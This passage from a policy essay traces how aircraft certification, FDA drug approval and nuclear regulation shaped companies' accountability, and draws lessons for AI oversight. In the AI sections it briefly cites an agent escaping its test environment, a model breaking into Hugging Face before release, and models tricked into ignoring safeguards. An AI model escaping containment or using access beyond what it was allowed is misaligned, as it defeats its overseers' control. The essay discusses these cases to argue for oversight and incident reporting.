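The aircraft may not even have met every rule. The review team couldn't work out how Boeing had satisfied one of the requirements for the autopilot. Most MAX aircraft also lacked a working alert to warn pilots that the two sensors disagreed, and Boeing knew this but kept delivering them. The alert was part of the certified design, so the FAA had a clear requirement to enforce. Its acting head said Boeing had been required to supply a working alert, but by September 2020 the agency still hadn't penalised the company over it.

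### A crime that depended on having a regulator

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can control a critical function of the aircraft without a pilot's command, and how it might fail. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work can face penalties. The disclosure rule closed an important gap, because the House committee had concluded that Boeing was not obliged to share the 10-second simulator result.

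In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States and, on the same day, agreed to defer the prosecution. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing pilots had misled the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots would need. According to The Texas Tribune (2023), the deal cost Boeing almost $250 million in fines, plus $500 million for the relatives of those who died.

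This charge depended on certification. Without an agency responsible for approving the aircraft and its training, Boeing could still have designed it badly, but there would have been no regulator to defraud. In October 2022, according to the Justice Department's page on the case, a federal judge ruled that relatives of the dead counted as victims of the crime. He reasoned that if Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have required better training and the pilots could have saved the planes.

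The charge also concerned only a deception about training, so it did not require a jury to decide whether Boeing should have used both sensors or whether its executives had put the schedule ahead of safety. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. In May, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to meet its compliance obligations. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

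In 2025, the department negotiated a new agreement not to prosecute Boeing, under which the company would pay $1.1 billion and improve its safety practices. The department argued that a trial might end with a verdict that spared Boeing any further punishment, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor thought the agreement did too little for accountability, but he concluded that he had no power to block it for that reason and dismissed the case in November.

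The Fifth Circuit (2026) left the dismissal in place on March 31, holding that the government hadn't violated the families' rights as crime victims. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the court had called the families' challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. In April, the families asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

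Boeing has paid large sums without facing a criminal trial. This is due more to prosecutors' bargaining than to certification, since Boeing's certificate gave it no immunity. But prosecutors would have had a stronger case if the regulator had known more about MCAS and raised objections that Boeing then ignored.

### What the families could win

The federal aviation statute describes the FAA's rules as minimum standards and preserves other legal remedies. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a type certificate generally doesn't prevent people from suing over a defective design. Apart from special cases such as the age limit on claims over small aircraft, a manufacturer can therefore cite its certificate as evidence of care but can't rely on it to end a lawsuit.

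Boeing did not seriously test that defence over the Ethiopian crash. In 2021, it accepted liability for compensating the victims' families, who gave up their claims for punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a company. Boeing confidentially settled nearly all of the dozens of lawsuits that followed the two crashes, according to La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026). The first jury award came in November 2025, when the husband of a woman who died won $28.45 million. Another family won $49.5 million in May 2026. In August, a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a United Nations employee, according to AFP's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026).

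*Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* (Finn, 2026) reports that Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, heard Boeing admit full responsibility for the crash in open court for the first time. This clearly mattered to her. But because Boeing had conceded liability, the juries only had to decide how much it owed, not who at Boeing knew what, or when. In Bovens's terms, the civil courts imposed consequences but obtained less of an explanation than a contested trial might have. Congress and the accident investigators did more to establish what had happened.

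Shareholders have also tried to hold Boeing to its public statements, accusing it in a proposed class action of overstating its commitment to safety before the door-plug accident. An appeals court decided in July 2026 that they could not proceed as a certified class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether Boeing's statements were true.

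### Boeing gets its checks back

The FAA took over the final checks on new MAX planes in 2019 and on Boeing's larger 787s in 2022. After the door-plug accident, it limited MAX production to 38 a month. That limit was a stronger sanction than many fines, because Boeing earns money by delivering planes.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took weekly turns checking new planes. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue the airworthiness certificates for all its MAX and 787 planes again (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month. The weekly turns were a sensible test of self-certification, but Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing results, and they may be less careful when it isn't. The comparison also covered finished planes, so it provides little evidence of whether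 Boeing would be candid about a new design.

The 2020 law evidently did not end undue pressure on the FAA's representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had reported feeling such pressure. But in September 2025, the FAA was still alleging a case of it, when it proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations around the time of the door-plug accident. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a plane that the representative believed did not meet the standards.

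### Why flying is still so safe

The MAX crashes were shocking partly because airliners so rarely crash. In the five years before the 2019 Joint Authorities Technical Review, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. In more than ten years, US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident. The review's chair, Christopher Hart, gave certification a major share of the credit. This record is strong evidence against the idea that government standards make an industry careless.

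Other arrangements supported certification, above all a system for learning from accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975 and doesn't certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA without defending its own approval. It can demand evidence and publish recommendations, but it can't force anyone to follow them. Its conclusions about the cause of an accident are not admissible in lawsuits for damages, although victims can use much of the underlying factual evidence. In September 2019, the board urged the FAA to reconsider what manufacturers assume about how pilots react to several alarms at once.

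Aviation also tries to learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain about six weeks earlier, after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's.

The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA's role matters because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that can't punish them.

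The protections that make it safer for a pilot to disclose a mistake are narrower than a safe harbour for manufacturers, because they don't excuse an airline or aircraft maker that injures someone. Airlines and manufacturers faced lawsuits throughout the decades when flying became safer, so nobody can tell from this record how safe flying would have been with certification alone.

### What carries over to AI developers

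Frontier developers also test their own products. A government that relied on their results would need enough experts to recognise which results mattered. Boeing's procedures encouraged its representatives to settle problems internally first, so the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that they be able to speak directly to FAA specialists without fear of reprisal. The same protection would help an AI company's safety testers, especially in the weeks before a release.

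A regulator's approval should also apply only to a particular version and use of a model. MCAS became much more dangerous after Boeing did some of its safety analysis, and an AI developer can change a model's abilities far more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. Brundage and colleagues propose that an AI audit should lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. For instance, if a developer gave a model tools that let it act without asking the user, an earlier finding that users could catch its mistakes should no longer count.

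That finding would still be suspect if the testers had been experts who knew what mistake to look for. Boeing relied on pilots to correct for a bad design within seconds, and AI developers may similarly rely on a tired employee to notice that an agent is doing something harmful. They should test that safeguard with ordinary users who don't know anything is about to go wrong.

Other parts of the aviation system would be harder to copy. A crash is obvious and flight recorders help investigators reconstruct it, while an AI model's part in a harm can stay hidden. An AI accident board would need developers to keep usable records, and would have to reconcile that with users' privacy. The FAA was able to ground every MAX in the country within days. A government could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it couldn't recall one whose weights thousands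 of people had already downloaded.

Incident reporting looks easier to adopt because it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model must be. Developers could report near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment without doing damage, to a body that removes identifying details and warns other developers. Companies would probably worry about helping competitors or supplying evidence for lawsuits. Aviation dealt with such worries by protecting the report while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation. A similar rule could give an AI developer credit for reporting an incident without giving it immunity for what it had done.

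## What did drug approval do to drug makers' accountability?

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. This requirement is the best historical evidence that a government standard can create accountability, because a company could once sell a poison and owe the government almost no explanation. Approval has had a much more mixed effect on drug makers' accountability in court. If two patients take chemically identical pills, one may be able to sue while the other cannot, depending on which company made the pills.

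### A poison that broke almost no law

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in a close chemical relative of antifreeze, and nobody had tested whether the mixture was poisonous. The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

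Selling an untested drug was legal. EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths* explains that the FDA could charge the company only with misbranding, on the grounds that an "elixir" had to contain alcohol and this one had none. The fines came to about $26,000. By October 1938, Time reported, families had collected more than $150,000 through lawsuits, nearly six times the amount of the fines.

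The owner, Samuel Massengill, said he regretted the deaths but denied any responsibility, saying "there was no error in the manufacture of the product", according to Appalachian History (2019). His defence rested almost entirely on compliance, and it was roughly accurate about the drug safety rules of 1937.

*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the deaths hastened the passage of a stalled bill in Congress to replace those rules. Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer had to send the FDA its safety evidence and proposed label before it could sell a new drug. But an application took effect automatically if the FDA did nothing for 60 days, and the FDA had to prove harm to keep a drug off the market, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

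When Frances Kelsey joined the FDA in 1960, seven full-time and four part-time employees reviewed every new drug application in the country, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). If they missed the 60-day deadline for an application, the drug could go on sale without review. One of Kelsey's first applications was for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe already prescribed widely. At the end of the 60 days, she asked the company, Merrell, for better evidence. She kept asking because Merrell hadn't shown that thalidomide was safe, though she didn't necessarily think it was dangerous.

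About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The drug caused more than 10,000 such defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. According to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, thalidomide never went on sale in the United States, but about 20,000 Americans took it in an unregulated trial, and the FDA later linked it to birth defects in 17 American babies.

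The 1962 law moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer, which now had to show that a drug was safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it worked. The FDA had to approve the drug before it could go on sale, so the company no longer benefited if the agency missed a deadline. According to the FDA, manufacturers also had to keep records of adverse events and report them promptly.

Once drugs needed approval, a company that couldn't answer the FDA's questions couldn't sell its drug. This penalty applied even if no victim had traced an injury to the drug and no jury had found the company careless. The company could also no longer profit from a lack of checks. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether their evidence of safety is good enough.

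The thalidomide case is limited evidence that requiring approval protects patients. The 1938 law gave Kelsey little help, and a less stubborn reviewer might well have approved the drug. The requirement also did not protect the people who took thalidomide in the trial, before approval.

### What each ruling left for the manufacturer to do

Once a regulator has approved a product, the manufacturer can argue that a jury should not second-guess the approval. The Supreme Court has considered this argument in four important cases since 2008, with quite different results.

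The manufacturer did best in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter, used to widen a blocked artery, burst inside Charles Riegel during heart surgery. The label warned against using it in arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres, but his doctor had inflated it to ten. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer over the catheter's design and label, among other things. The Court ruled against them 8–1 because a 1976 law contained a preemption clause for medical devices.

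The ruling covers only devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, which averaged 1,200 hours per application. Most new high-risk devices don't go through it. In 2005 the FDA approved 32 devices this way and cleared 3,148 others after a much lighter check that they were equivalent to older products. The Court had earlier allowed lawsuits over devices in the second group, so manufacturers have the most legal protection for the devices that the FDA has examined most thoroughly.

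After *Riegel*, the manufacturer of a fully approved device still has to build it as approved, report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and ask permission before making any change that affects safety. States can still let patients sue over a breach of those federal duties, but the Court declined to decide whether the Riegels' lawsuit included such a claim. According to the Legal Examiner, Justice Ginsburg, who dissented, noted that the Court had also not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

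Prescription drugs have no such clause. In April 2000, a Vermont clinic treated Diana Levine, a professional musician, for a migraine. A physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan into her vein, some of it reached an artery, and she developed gangrene. Doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The label warned about gangrene but had no specific warning against injecting the drug directly. Giving it through a drip removes almost all of the danger. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because the clinic had already settled.

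Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the FDA had approved the label. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine 6–3, mainly because an FDA regulation lets the manufacturer of a brand-name drug strengthen a warning first and get approval afterwards. Wyeth could have strengthened its warning at any time, and Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations. The majority held that the manufacturer is responsible for its label as long as the drug is on the market. The FDA had argued since 2006 that its approval should block such lawsuits, but two of its former commissioners, Donald Kennedy and David Kessler, supported Levine in a brief by Sabbeth and Vladeck (2008).

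Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy made a similar claim and lost. Their doctors prescribed Reglan, a brand-name drug for digestive problems, but their pharmacists gave them the cheaper generic version, as state law allowed. After several years on the drug, both women developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder. They argued that the generic manufacturers should have given a stronger warning.

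In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that patients couldn't sue generic drug manufacturers under state law for inadequate warnings. Under a 1984 federal law, a generic manufacturer can skip the expensive clinical trials if it shows that its drug is equivalent to the brand-name one, but it must use the same label. The regulation that let Wyeth strengthen its warning doesn't let a generic manufacturer change that label. State law therefore required a change that federal law prohibited, and federal law prevails. The generic companies could have asked the FDA to get the brand-name label changed, but a 5–4 majority thought this irrelevant because the companies couldn't have made the change themselves.

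Justice Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion, conceded that from the patients' point of view the distinction "makes little sense". Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a patient's rights now depended on the "happenstance" of what the pharmacist had dispensed, the Pink Sheet reported. In most states the patient can't sue the brand-name company either, because it didn't make the pill. Two years later, the Court also threw out a $21 million award to Karen Bartlett, whom a generic painkiller had left disfigured and nearly blind. Her claim was about the drug's design, according to Legal Newsline, so alleging a design defect did not avoid the rule.

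New dangers are less common in generic drugs, which usually reach the market only after years of experience with the original. But generics fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, so a rule limited to generics still covers most of the prescription drugs people take.

In the last case, *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the company had asked for a warning and been refused. Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax strengthens bones, but it may also stop tiny cracks from healing, and some women's thigh bones broke with almost no force. One doctor told Merck that hospital staff had begun calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture". In 2008 Merck proposed a warning about "stress fractures". The FDA rejected the wording, partly because it wasn't clear that stress fractures were the same problem. It invited Merck to try again, but Merck withdrew the application. About two years later, the FDA ordered a proper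 warning.

The Court held that a company in this position can block a lawsuit only if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA then told the company it would not approve the warning. A judge decides whether both happened. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Merck had met the test. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that it hadn't, because the FDA's letter was ambiguous, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025).

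| Ruling | Could the company strengthen its warning alone? | What the company still had to do | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Riegel* (approved device) | Not without FDA permission | Build the device as approved and report injuries | Claims over design and label barred |
| *Wyeth* (brand-name drug) | Yes | Keep the warning adequate | Can sue |
| *Mensing* (generic drug) | No | Copy the brand-name label | Claims over the label barred |
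| *Albrecht* (brand-name drug, warning refused) | Yes, unless the FDA would have rejected it | Tell the FDA everything and get a clear refusal | Can sue unless the company proves both |

The *Albrecht* rule gives a company a reason to tell the regulator about a danger, because the company gets no protection for anything it held back. *Mensing* gives generic manufacturers little such incentive. A generic manufacturer that learns of a new danger may have a duty to tell the FDA, but it doesn't become liable for the old label if it keeps quiet.

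### Michigan's immunity and the vaccine fund

A state can also protect companies under its own law. In 1995 Michigan became the only state to give drug manufacturers nearly complete immunity if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The state hoped to attract pharmaceutical companies, but in 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor.

Michigan's law had an exception for companies that had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. As written, the exception was much like the first half of the *Albrecht* test, but patients could hardly use it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2001 that patients can't sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA. One federal appeals court concluded that Michigan patients therefore needed a finding of fraud by the federal government. Another disagreed, and the Supreme Court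 split 4–4 on the question in 2008. Michigan repealed the immunity in December 2023. An AI safe harbour could easily repeat this mistake if it excluded dishonest developers but let only the regulator establish their dishonesty.

In 1986 Congress gave vaccine makers a more generous bargain, setting up a no-fault compensation fund that injured patients must try before they sue. A family that rejects the fund's decision can still go to court, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) that the family can't claim the company should have designed a safer vaccine. Justice Scalia reasoned that manufacturers paid for the fund in exchange for avoiding lawsuits, and that taxing their vaccines without giving them real protection from those suits would hardly have drawn them back into the market. Justice Sotomayor objected that nobody would now make manufacturers keep up with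 advances in vaccine design.

The fund is much fairer to victims than Michigan's law was. It is weaker on accountability, because a parent doesn't have to prove what the company knew and so doesn't need to find out. That weakness may be acceptable for vaccines, which governments recommend to nearly everyone and health agencies keep studying after approval. It would matter more in AI, where much of the relevant knowledge stays inside the companies.

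### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its main attraction was that it caused fewer stomach problems than older drugs. To prove this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, a common painkiller. The results in March 2000 showed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but about 0.4% of patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

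The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck publicly favoured the naproxen explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an internal email that month that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there" and connected them to how Vioxx worked.

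The FDA knew about the heart attacks too. It had the VIGOR data in 2000, and its outside advisers discussed them in public in February 2001. That September it sent Merck a warning letter for playing down the heart risk in its marketing. But the agency could not order a label change until 2007, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002, when the heart attack results were added to the label without the FDA's most prominent type of warning.

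Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another of its own trials found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The lawsuits revealed a good deal about Merck's conduct, including Scolnick's email, but most came after the withdrawal and so didn't lead to the discovery of the danger. A memo that lawyers obtained showed that Merck employees who co-wrote the main VIGOR article had known, before it appeared, about three more heart attacks among Vioxx patients, which would have raised the total from 17 to 20, against four for naproxen. Merck replied that the three came after the trial's cut-off date. The FDA had the full figures, but doctors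 who relied on the article didn't.

Litigation documents also revealed data on deaths that the FDA had not seen in time. Merck had tested Vioxx on people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. By April 2001, its own analysis showed significantly more deaths among those taking Vioxx than among those taking a placebo. The figures it sent to the FDA that summer left out many deaths that occurred after patients had stopped taking the drug, which made the difference look smaller. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal published this comparison in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2008. Merck disputed their interpretation, but outsiders could now debate the figures.

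Merck fought the early cases one by one and won more than it lost. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion, a little under two years of Vioxx sales at their 2003 level, to settle most of about 27,000 lawsuits without admitting fault. In 2011 Merck also agreed to pay $950 million to resolve government claims, and pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Michigan's immunity still applied that year, and a state court held that the immunity prevented even the state government from recovering what it had spent on Vioxx for poor patients.

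### Do juries see what regulators miss?

In a passage quoted by Plaintiff Magazine's *Wyeth v. Levine*, the *Wyeth* majority observed that the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers know more about their products, and that lawsuits "uncover unknown drug hazards". Vioxx supports the first two points better than the third, because a lawsuit can't run a clinical trial, though it gives someone the motive and the legal power to go through records the company already has.

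That can still be valuable. Reports of amputations after Phenergan injections had been accumulating since the 1960s, and Wyeth and the FDA corresponded about the label for 17 years. Yet the trial judge found no evidence that either had given more than "passing attention" to whether doctors should use a drip. Levine's lawyers compiled the reports and raised that question.

Justice Scalia made the best-known argument against letting juries decide. In *Riegel*, he wrote that a jury sees only the harm from a more dangerous design, because the patients who benefited from it "are not represented in court". The same problem affects labels. A company that fears lawsuits may add every possible warning. Doctors may then overlook the important ones, or patients may refuse a drug that would have helped them. WLF (2025), a business-oriented legal group, argued in support of Merck that Congress never meant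 lay jurors to rewrite a label that the FDA had reviewed.

The first Vioxx trial is a good example for this side. In 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had taken the drug. Texas law capped the award at about a tenth of that, and in 2008 an appeals court threw it out because there wasn't enough evidence that Vioxx had caused his death. But juries don't always side with patients. Merck won most of its Vioxx trials, and in 2013 the jury in the first Fosamax fracture case to reach a verdict unanimously found for the company, according to Tavrn's *Fosamax Lawsuit* (2026).

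The argument from expertise is convincing when the experts considered the danger with all the evidence and decided against a warning, but much weaker when they never considered it. *Albrecht* draws the line in about the right place, though applying it has been slow. The people suing over Fosamax broke their legs between 1999 and 2010, and Tavrn reports that 550 federal cases were still pending in July 2026.

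### An FDA for AI

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2017, and others have since applied the idea to frontier models. *Certified Safe* (2024), one of the more detailed versions, would require the largest AI projects to get a regulator's permission before starting a large training run and again before releasing the model. Monitoring would continue after release. The developer would have to produce the evidence of safety, as a drug maker does. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, made a similar proposal in *Safe before sale* (2023).

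Requiring permission to train addresses a weakness in the FDA's original approach. Thalidomide harmed American babies without ever going on sale, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face hadn't been released either. A rule that applied only at release would have covered neither case. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would have to rely on forecasts and the developer's precautions, because the model wouldn't exist yet.

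In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a leading historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found that the analogy between drugs and AI fits badly in several places. A pill contains a fixed molecule, and the FDA approves it for named conditions at a stated dose. What an AI regulator would be approving is much less clear, since a developer can update a model every week, other companies can build on it, and users can use it for purposes nobody tested. For many AI dangers, experts can't estimate even roughly how likely the harm is. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think governments would first need better tests and some experience with lighter regulation.

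*Certified Safe* notes that the FDA has authorised more than 800 medical devices that use AI. Each device has a defined task, such as finding a tumour on a scan, so it is much easier to test than a general-purpose model.

Delay is another serious objection. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other researchers dispute how much of the decline the law caused, but some patients surely died waiting for drugs that worked. A regulator gets blamed mainly for the victims of bad drugs, who are easier to count than the patients who died waiting. An AI agency would have the same incentive to refuse approval. It would also depend on the developers for expertise and perhaps for fees, and OpenAI or Google could afford a long approval process more easily than a new competitor could.

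Congress would still have to decide how much protection approval should give in court. If it copied the device law, the developer of an approved model might be nearly immune from lawsuits over the model's design, and the agency would have to review models well enough to justify that. If it copied the rules for brand-name drugs, the developer would remain responsible for adding safeguards as new dangers appeared. A small company that builds a product on another developer's approved model might have no right to alter the model's safeguards, so a court could excuse it for the same reason as generic drug manufacturers. Unless the law kept the original developer responsible, someone injured by the product might be unable to hold either company liable.

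## What did nuclear regulation do to plant operators' accountability?

Before 1979, American nuclear regulation made plant operators answer in great detail for whether they had followed the rules, but much less for whether their plants were safe. The best-known reform came from the operators, who began to inspect one another. Their system seems to have worked well at most plants, but it depends on secrecy and makes a company answerable to its peers and its insurer rather than to the people who live near the reactor.

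### Meeting the rules at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation reached the public.

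President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission found that the nuclear industry and its federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe. The rules were so numerous and complicated that companies concentrated on satisfying them instead of looking for dangers.

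The clearest example is the operators' training, which met the NRC's standards. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commission called those standards "shallow" and inadequate for the accident. The plant's owner could therefore truthfully say that its staff had received the approved training.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power, so it wasn't damaged. An engineer at the supplier of both reactors urged the company to warn its customers, but the warning didn't reach Three Mile Island.

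The Kemeny Commission thought the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants. Congress had created the agency partly to separate regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but an NRC commissioner said it was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". If a safety problem affected many plants, the NRC labelled it "generic" and could then license each plant without solving it. An AI regulator might be tempted to do the same with a weakness that every company's models share, such as how easily users can trick them into ignoring their safeguards.

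The NRC proposed to fine the owner $155,000, the most the law allowed. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion.

### How operators inspect one another

The Kemeny Commission wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979, two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of this experiment, Joseph Rees judges it a surprising success. The title refers to the risk that another accident at the worst plant could turn the public against all the companies.

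The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies and described how its inspections work. About every two years, a team of around 20 people inspects each plant. Some are permanent INPO staff, and the others are on loan from utilities other than the one being inspected. They spend two weeks analyzing data from the plant and two weeks at the site, where they watch people work and handle simulated emergencies. INPO discourages box-ticking and doesn't write its reports as checklists.

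INPO then grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggers a shutdown. At an annual conference, INPO's president reveals all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. In 2010, 26 people were in that room, and about 40% of plants had the top grade. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

This is a forum in Bovens's sense, and it is hard to fool because everyone there runs nuclear plants. It also has financial consequences, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer charges less to cover damage to plants with good grades. The insurer's staff can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies. A utility that left INPO would probably lose this coverage.

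If a company doesn't fix serious problems that INPO finds at its plant, INPO can also turn to the NRC. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but it wasn't satisfied with the company's response. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down in 1987. A panel of industry experts that INPO had assembled condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

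This story is proof of INPO's power, as people usually say, but INPO probably could not have brought about this outcome alone. It had been complaining for more than two years before the government closed the plant. Peer pressure then helped to remove the managers.

The industry's record improved. The National Commission reported that plants ran more efficiently than in the 1980s and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. It gave INPO part of the credit. This seems fair, but nobody can say how large a part, because the NRC had also changed its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities earn more when their reactors shut down less often.

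INPO keeps its grades confidential because it believes plant staff will speak more freely if it does. The utilities commissioned a review in 1985 and rejected only one of its recommendations, which was to publicly name the best and worst plants. A group founded by Ralph Nader spent years suing the NRC for INPO's reports. It lost in 1992, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold information that companies had provided voluntarily and didn't normally publish.

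AI developers would find this system harder to run. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so an inspector from another company posed little competitive threat. The head of the US offshore drilling agency told the oil spill inquiry that oil companies might refuse to let rivals see their technology, and AI developers have at least as much to keep from their rivals. They share the utilities' basic problem because, as Trout notes, an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation. But each developer would prefer its rivals to pay for preventing one.

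### The hole at Davis-Besse

The water that cools many reactors contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, some of this water leaked through cracked tubes onto the reactor's steel lid. On March 5, 2002, workers found that the acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the pressure, which it wasn't designed to do. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

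The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the plant's operator, the regulator and the industry could have prevented the corrosion of the reactor's lid. Since at least 1996, the operator had restarted the reactor after each refuelling without properly assessing the acid deposits on the lid. Some were reddish brown, an obvious sign of rusting steel. Staff tried to remove them with putty knives and vacuum cleaners on poles, because the openings in the surrounding structure were too small for better tools. Engineers first proposed larger openings in 1990. The operator cancelled that project, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times, reasoning that safety didn't require it.

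The company's paperwork illustrates Kemeny's warning. In 1994 an engineer questioned whether the company had been right to close a commitment on inspecting the tubes. The company closed his query too, noting that the NRC had recommended but not required a more thorough visual inspection. In 2000, a cleaning that left some of the acid in place was recorded as done "without deviations".

The NRC also failed. In 2001, after other plants found dangerous cracks, it asked operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect them by December 31. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until its next refuelling in the spring. The NRC prepared an order to shut the plant down, but let the reactor run until February 16 after the company sent more information. The agency had also accepted the industry's assurances about corrosion without checking some of the assumptions behind them. Lochbaum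 (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response* that the NRC announced Davis-Besse was among the country's top-performing plants on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how far the corrosion had reduced safety.

INPO had been inspecting plants about every two years, so its teams must have visited Davis-Besse several times while the deposits were building up. Their visits didn't lead the company to clean the lid. Afterwards INPO identified the root cause as putting production ahead of safety and warned the utilities that this might be a wider problem (Schaefer, 2002, *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*). The report was blunt and useful but confidential, and the public learned of it through a leak to the *New York Times*.

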